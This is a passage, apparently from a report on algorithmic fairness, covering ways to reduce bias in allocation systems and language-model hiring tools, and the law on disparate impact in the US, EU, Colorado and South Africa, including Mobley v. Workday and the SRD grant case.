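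When a firm trains many models and picks the least unequal, part of any improvement is luck. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, picked the least unequal of 100 models on one set of records and then tested it on another. On a dataset of American incomes, the chosen model's gap in selection rates was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's for one type of model and one point smaller for another. On a smaller German credit dataset, the improvement was not statistically significant. In one of the income tests, the chosen model was the least unequal of the hundred on the new records only 37 per cent of the time, so a firm acting in good faith will often reject a model that would have been fairer.

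The search can also miss most of the fair options. An employer who needs ten qualified people and has 25 qualified applicants can choose from over 3.2 million possible groups, all of which meet that need equally well. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a study of health-care allocation, samples of equally good models missed many of the less unequal choices. The models learned from the same records, so they could all rate the same qualified people as risky. Each model also produced only one choice, because the standard practice is to select the people ranked highest.

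### Separate cut-offs for different groups

If a score means different things in different groups, a designer can give each group its own cut-off without changing the model. The support programme described earlier predicts cost, where recorded cost = need × access. Access is 1.0 in one group and 0.7 in the other. Each group has 1,000 members, with need spread evenly from 0 to 120. A single cost cut-off of 70 fills 583 places. Allocating the same number of places by need would admit everyone with a need of at least 85, which requires a cost cut-off of 85 for the first group and 59.5 for the second.

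| | Single cut-off of 70 | Cut-offs of 85 and 59.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with full access | 417 | 292 |
| Selected with reduced access | 167 | 292 |
| Lowest need selected, full access | 70 | 85 |
| Lowest need selected, reduced access | 100 | 85 |

The change moves 125 places from people with needs between 70 and 85 to people with needs between 85 and 100. This is a real loss for the first group, but the programme now helps people who need it more. In some settings, the law forbids cut-offs of this kind even when they correct a known error.

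The correction relies on a group average, so it misjudges individuals who differ from it. A member of the second group who has full access and a need of 60 gets in, while a member of the first group with a need of 84 does not. The correction also goes out of date when access changes. If better clinics raise the second group's access to 0.9 and nobody updates the cut-offs, the programme overcorrects, because that group's members qualify at a need of 66 and everyone else at 85. To prevent this, somebody has to keep measuring need independently of the score, and it would usually be better to use those measurements to replace the target.

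A designer can also produce equality by making one group worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a screening tool misses 10 per cent of 900 sick people in the majority and 30 per cent of 100 sick people in a minority. If the designer raises the majority's cut-off until the tool misses 30 per cent of them too, the miss rates are equal, but the tool now misses 270 people in the majority instead of 90 and still misses 30 in the minority. An auditor who looks only at the gap between the groups would record a success, so a fair report has to give each group's results before and after the change.

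Levelling down makes some people worse off without benefiting anyone, unlike moving a scarce good to someone with a stronger claim. The kidney credit moved people up a queue and so could have pushed others back, but the data show little sign that it reduced the number of transplants those others received.

### Lotteries among close candidates

The last place to intervene is the final selection of recipients. Rankings separate people whose scores differ by less than the score's margin of error. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) reports that in one standard set of American census records, 95 per cent of people share their recorded characteristics with both high earners and low earners. No model could use those records to distinguish high earners from low earners who have the same recorded characteristics.

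Jain, Creel and Wilson build on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness concerns claims, meaning what people are owed. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, they should get equal chances. Broome thought it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should get no chance, so he proposed lotteries in which stronger claims have better odds. If three people have claims of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 to one place, a ranking would always give it to the first person, while a lottery with odds proportional to their claims would give them chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent.

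Full lotteries have a serious drawback when claims differ a lot. A patient who would gain one year of life might receive an organ instead of one who would gain ten. A partial lottery limits this problem by drawing lots only among candidates the evidence cannot separate. Suppose a programme has 100 places. It admits 80 applicants who are clearly above the cut-off and draws the other 20 from 40 applicants too close to separate. If the upper half of those 40 would succeed 62 per cent of the time and the lower half 58 per cent, the ranking would produce 12.4 successes on average from the last 20 places, and the lottery 12. In return for that small loss, 20 people who would otherwise have had no chance of a place each get a 50 per cent chance.

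Lotteries also reduce the repeated exclusion that shared rankings cause. Someone with an even chance in each of five draws would lose all five only about 3 per cent of the time. The draws have to be independent, because if a vendor drew once and sold the result to every client, the same people would lose everywhere. Lotteries have already allocated places at some public schools and medical schools, as well as some Covid-19 treatments.

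A partial lottery can be fair only if the score's target is roughly right, because the lottery does nothing for people whom a biased score has pushed well below the cut-off. In the support programme with a single cut-off of 70, a person with reduced access and a need of 90 scores 63, so a draw among people who score between 65 and 75 would leave that person out.

### Repairing language models

An institution that uses a language model usually can't retrain it, and there is no formula to correct. The simplest fix is to instruct the model not to consider race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that biases returned despite such instructions when hiring tasks included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed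 by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions can also widen a gap by accident. In Lukk's test, asking models to favour those who would benefit most increased the penalty for people who had caused their own need.

Hiding a person's identity works best when the model reacts to an explicit label, as with ethnicity in Rozado's tests. Even with names also deleted, clues such as dialect remain, and Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer a candidate's background from the college they attended. Hiding an applicant's disability can also hide what the employer would need to adapt.

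Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can intervene more precisely. A model represents a résumé as long lists of numbers. Researchers compare these lists for people of different races or genders to find the direction in which the lists differ. Before the model answers, they shift every candidate's numbers to the same neutral point along that direction. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, this usually brought the gap between groups below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent, with little loss of ability. This is the strongest result for any of these repairs, but it covers only race and gender in hiring. Researchers also have to list the groups in advance, and they need control of the model, which customers of a commercial service seldom have.

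It's less clear that editing is the right approach for disability. Wang and colleagues found that post-training put disability at an internal disadvantage to race and gender in both Olmo 3 and the much larger Qwen 2.5-72B. Neutralising the disability label might remove the penalty, but it might also stop the model from recognising that a gap in someone's career has an explanation, or that a job could be adapted.

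Changing the training data could teach a model to treat such facts properly, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether adding examples about disability would help. Such training can fail when data are scarce. Han and colleagues' data covered only 372 different questions, and they blame this for their models copying the most common human answer. Developers can also change how preference training combines people's judgments, for instance by protecting the worst-off group, but this doesn't supply missing examples.

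### Are people fairer, or harder to repair?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, its caseworkers went back to screening applications alone. The city's tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told journalists that returning to the old process was also a decision, since that process was biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

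In Wang and colleagues' comparison, human employers penalised disabled applicants far more than language models did, and decades of correspondence tests show no noticeable improvement in how employers treat disabled or Black applicants. A written rule is also easier to change than thousands of habits. OPTN could remove race from transplant decisions across the country on a single date, and laboratory records made it possible to calculate how much time each patient had lost. Nobody could calculate this for patients whose doctors had been slow to refer them.

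But a system that is easy to change may still go unchanged. The race adjustment stayed in use for more than 20 years even though it was printed on laboratory reports. Amsterdam had the outcome data, money and will to fix its system, but the fix did not hold for new applicants. A fault in a widely used model also affects more people than one firm's prejudice does, and the patterns Wang and colleagues found appeared in models from every vendor they tested.

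People subject to these decisions may object to more than unequal error rates. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. Anke van der Vliet, a member of Amsterdam's Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers were biased and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on benefit levels, paperwork and its suspicion of claimants.

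Amsterdam's bias test of its caseworkers is a useful precedent, because institutions rarely measure human decisions before replacing them. But according to the Pulitzer Center, the city made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias, and by June 2025 it had postponed a promised report on the subject several times.

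## What the law requires and how people can challenge a decision

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because one official decided to. People who think a system has treated them unfairly can rarely count on an official to stop it, so they need to show that its use was illegal. In American law, the two main ways to prove discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact. British and EU law make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

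### One lending model, two legal theories

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if its effects are unequal and unjustified.

Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant who has spent a year or more out of work in the past decade, and approves 80 per cent of the rest. The model has no data on applicants' sex. More women than men have such a gap, often because they stopped work to raise children.

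| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No long gap in work | 900 | 700 |
| Approved | 720 | 560 |
| Approval rate | 72% | 56% |

If the lender adopted the rule in order to turn women away, a rejected woman could sue for disparate treatment, but she would need evidence of that purpose. If the model simply learned from old loans that gaps were associated with missed payments, no such evidence exists. She could still sue for disparate impact, because that claim can start from differences in approval rates rather than proof of the lender's purpose.

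She would not win on the approval rates alone. The lender can answer that the rule meets a legitimate business need, and she can reply that another method would meet it as well with a smaller disparity. If a model that used past repayments instead of work gaps would approve 71 per cent of men and 68 per cent of women, with no more defaults, the lender would have no good defence. If no other method predicted default as well, the lender could keep the rule, even though it rejects women at a higher rate.

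The St George's program would count as disparate treatment because it classified applicants by race and sex and marked some of them down. The American health-care cost algorithm did neither, so people could challenge it only under a legal theory based on effects.

### When a correction is unequal treatment

The lender might try to correct the disparity by setting a lower cut-off for women. It would then refuse a loan to a man who scored 640 but grant one to a woman with the same score. The man could sue for disparate treatment, because the law protects men as well as women, and the lender's intention to correct an unfair score would not be a defence.

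The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on job tests. Discarding test results can also be unlawful. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for the candidates who had lost their chance of promotion. The city had feared a disparate impact suit, but the Court held that it needed strong evidence that it would lose such a suit.

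It is safer to change the model for everyone, for example by no longer counting gaps in work history. Developers still use data on sex to choose between models, but two applicants with the same record get the same answer. The Supreme Court is now considering how far an institution may go in choosing a neutral rule because of its effect on a group.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order's main argument is that firms afraid of being sued over unequal outcomes will balance their decisions by race, which is itself discrimination.

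The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, followed with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, describes the change. Regulation B had recognised an "effects test" for credit discrimination since 1977. Now a neutral criterion violates the regulation only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A model that learned about work gaps from old loans would not violate it. The lender might be in compliance even after seeing the approval rates, because American courts generally distinguish knowing about an effect from intending it.

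The rule also limits special credit programmes, which lenders can use to reach groups that ordinary standards shut out. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to choose participants.

The legal dispute is mostly about what Congress wrote in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB argues that the Act does not provide for an effects test. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, that Congress modelled it on employment law, and that regulators of both parties read it this way for decades. Opponents of disparate impact claims answer that the Act lacks the federal housing law's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable, a phrase that describes a result. The Supreme Court relied on the housing law's wording when it upheld disparate impact claims under that law in 2015.

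The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued to strike down the credit rule, arguing that it conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB did not properly answer the public's comments, and that its acting director had no authority to issue it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Even if the rule survives, a borrower can ask a court to read the Act differently, because since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Business groups are arguing the opposite view in court. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) records that the Chamber asked a federal appeals court to hold that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims at all. The credit union won in August, but the Chamber reports a narrower holding, that the lower court had not abused its discretion in ruling against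 the claim.

In other fields, the theory's position depends on the statute:

- **Employment.** Congress wrote the burdens of proof for disparate impact into law in 1991, so an executive order cannot repeal it. Federal agencies can stop bringing such cases, which leaves them to private claimants.
- **Housing and mortgages.** The 2015 ruling still stands, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject. That month the Supreme Court also declined to hear a mortgage case that raised disparate impact, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). Declining a case settles nothing about the law.
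- **Federally funded programmes, including schools and hospitals.** The main civil rights law for these, Title VI, does not allow private disparate impact suits, as Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* explains. A Black patient whom the cost algorithm passed over could not have used it to sue over the algorithm's effects.

### The school admissions case at the Supreme Court

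On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. Pupils enter a lottery if they do well enough on standardised tests, but those from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. A group of parents says the district designed this policy to admit fewer Asian Americans. The district calls it a "colorblind lottery", according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026).

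Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian Americans' share of places was no lower than their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will consider whether people who challenge a neutral policy as racially discriminatory must prove that the targeted group did worse overall, relative to its share of the applicant pool (Somin, 2026, *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*).

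Suppose a group makes up 40 per cent of applicants and 60 per cent of those admitted, and officials change the criteria to cut its share of admissions to 45 per cent. Under the lower courts' test, the group has no case because its share of admissions is still larger than its share of applicants. The parents argue that this lets a government set racial targets and meet them without any inquiry into its motives. Somin, a law professor whose wife represented the plaintiffs in a similar earlier case, agrees with the parents. The district denies any racial purpose, and a policy that takes account of school poverty can open places to pupils with fewer advantages.

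The case is about how to prove intentional discrimination, so the validity of laws against disparate impact isn't directly at issue. But the ruling could still affect attempts to correct algorithms. If a public body dropped an input because that input kept out Black applicants, it would also be adopting a neutral rule with a group in mind, and a win for the parents could make the change easier to challenge. According to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the ruling could also affect employment law.

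### State law and Colorado's change of course

States can keep disparate impact in their own laws regardless of what federal agencies do. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that an unjustified disparity may still be illegal there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

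Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further by requiring organisations to take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems before anyone complained. In May 2026, before that act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new duties, described in DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), cover technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. An organisation must tell people before it uses such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the technology's role and offer a meaningful human review. Developers must document a system's intended uses, limits and training data.

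Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply to these decisions, and courts will divide liability between developer and user according to fault. But only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and someone who never got the required notice can't sue over it. The new law also leaves out technology used to prevent fraud. It would cover a benefits office that used AI to decide who was eligible, but might not cover one that used AI to choose whom to investigate, as the Dutch and British systems did.

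There is a reasonable case for the narrower law, because firms can tell whether they have sent a notice. It is much harder to know whether they have done enough to prevent discrimination, particularly when fairness measures conflict. But the old duty gave organisations a reason to compare groups. A rejected applicant can't detect a disparity from an explanation of one decision, because disparities show up only across many decisions.

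### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software company whose tools help employers screen job applicants. Three more plaintiffs have since joined. The plaintiffs allege that the tools discriminate by race, age, sex and disability. No court has found that the tools do so. The rulings so far have decided which claims may go forward.

The judge, Rita Lin, refused in 2024 to dismiss the whole case. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. Her order of 22 June 2026, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe in detail, settled several more points:

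- California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when applicants and jobs are in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that the company runs its screening from California.
- Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, so the plaintiffs don't first have to show that an employer is liable.
- One plaintiff may argue that the software screens out disabled people through clues such as medical leave.
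- A claim of discrimination against Asian Americans failed because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it. The judge did not rule on whether such discrimination had occurred.

The ruling on direct liability matters most for systems that many employers share. If the claim succeeds, applicants could hold one vendor responsible for a fault that affects them at hundreds of firms. Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

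In May a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not see Workday's bias-testing data, because legal privilege covered it: Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A company can therefore test for bias and keep the results from the people who say they suffered it. The privilege may also encourage testing, since a firm that had to hand over every result might prefer not to test.

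On 10 November Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises its filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It adds that employers switch on and configure the features, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not record it. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because any large set of job applications includes rejections, and the comparison does not show whether older people's rejection rates differed.

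The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If the applicants have to proceed separately, few will be able to afford it. But Workday has a point about differences between jobs. As at pymetrics, nearly equal results overall can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, so a single nationwide comparison could miss real discrimination as easily as implicate the wrong employer.

### European duties and their delay

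The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on organisations that apply whether or not anyone sues. It classes many allocation systems as high-risk, including those for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, check training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and override its output. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

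These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready, so firms would not have known how to comply. The delay means that nobody has to carry out these checks on a hiring or benefits system for another 16 months.

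EU equality law already forbids indirect discrimination by race or sex in employment. Under the EU's data protection law, people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, an institution could avoid the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp decisions based on the score.

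### South Africa's automated relief grant

South Africans have challenged an automated system on a different ground, arguing that it kept people from something the constitution promises them. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with little or no income. The grant now pays R370 a month, about $23, to some eight million people. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and automated checks decided whether they were poor enough to qualify.

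One check searched government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records. These were often out of date, so a person who had lost a job could still appear to have one. Another check treated every bank deposit as income. Suppose a woman earns R300 in a month, and her brother deposits R400 for her to pass on to their mother. Her account shows R700, which is above the limit of R624, so she loses the grant for that month. The check used deposits as a proxy target for being able to support oneself, and even without machine learning, it made errors for people who share accounts or handle money for relatives.

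People refused by mistake could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so they had no way to show what a deposit was for. In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Roberts (2026) reports that, according to the challengers, the database checks had a 33 per cent error rate and 99 per cent of appeals were rejected. Researchers estimated in 2021 that the system had wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

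The fall in approvals from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April is also widely cited, but it is a less reliable measure of the harm from automation because the income limit was cut from R595 to R350 that same month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process. However, after a settlement raised the limit to R624, approvals rose to 8.3 million by March 2023 with the automated checks still in place.

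The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court and won in January 2025. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) held that the online-only rule and both automated checks were unconstitutional. The judge found that the government had kept using the checks partly to limit the number of recipients and save money. He ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, that people must be able to apply at an office, and that they may bring new evidence on appeal. He also ordered a plan to raise the grant and the income limit.

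The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports the arguments. The government's lawyers said that any large benefit needs checks against fraud, and that having people process some 15 million cases would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury put the cost of the challengers' demands at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. The dispute over that figure is therefore mostly about how generous the grant should be, although the government had also told the High Court that ignoring irregular deposits would cost tens of billions. The judges asked why people who cannot afford a phone could not get help at an office. The court had still not ruled on 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling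 on SRD grant*.

South Africa's constitution gives everyone who cannot support themselves a right of access to social assistance, within the state's means. The judge could therefore ask directly whether the checks identified the people in need, and the challengers did not have to show that the system treated one group worse than another. Few countries have such a right that courts can enforce. Elsewhere, a system that wrongly rejects poor people at the same rate in every group may not break any discrimination law.

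### Notice, explanation, review and a say

People subject to an allocation decision may have a right to know that a system was involved, to learn why it reached its result, or to have a person review the decision. They are much less likely to have a say in what the system should predict or maximise.

| | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Say in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Before use | After an adverse decision | After an adverse decision | None |
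| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Before use | On request | Right to opt out, unless the firm offers an appeal to a person | None |
| EU data protection law, for fully automated decisions | Yes | On request | On request | Consultation "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | On request | Staff must oversee the system | None |
| South Africa's High Court order, under appeal | Not covered | Not covered | Help at an office, and new evidence on appeal | None |

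The other rights are hard to use if people don't receive notice. Experts told Reuters that there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used it.

An explanation is most useful when a decision rests on a factual error. American lenders must still tell rejected applicants why, and someone who learns that the reason was a debt already repaid can correct the record. Explanations are less useful when the system predicts the wrong thing, such as patients' costs instead of how ill they are. The hospital could have truthfully told a Black patient that the algorithm predicted low costs for her, but she would not have learned that it predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally ill white patients.

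Human review can catch a badly chosen target if the reviewer looks at what the decision should depend on and has the power to act on it. The doctors who made the final decisions in that hospital corrected little of the bias. South Africa's appeals could correct almost nothing while applicants had no way to explain a deposit. California's rules apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so a firm may avoid them by keeping a person involved, even if that person changes very little.

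People can object to a system's objective before it harms them only if they have a say in setting it. EU data protection law comes closest to giving them that say. An organisation planning high-risk processing must seek the views of those affected "where appropriate", but it doesn't have to follow them. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council and then went ahead against its advice. A binding vote would give benefit recipients more power, though taxpayers and people who have not yet applied also have a stake in how a city checks claims.

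The law offers the least help to people with minority preferences. The 40 residents who wanted music rooms and got ten sports facilities have not faced discrimination in the legal sense, because a taste for music is not a protected characteristic. If they received notice, they would learn how the town had counted their votes, and a reviewer would confirm that it had counted correctly. But to get any music rooms, they would need a say in the rule for dividing the budget.
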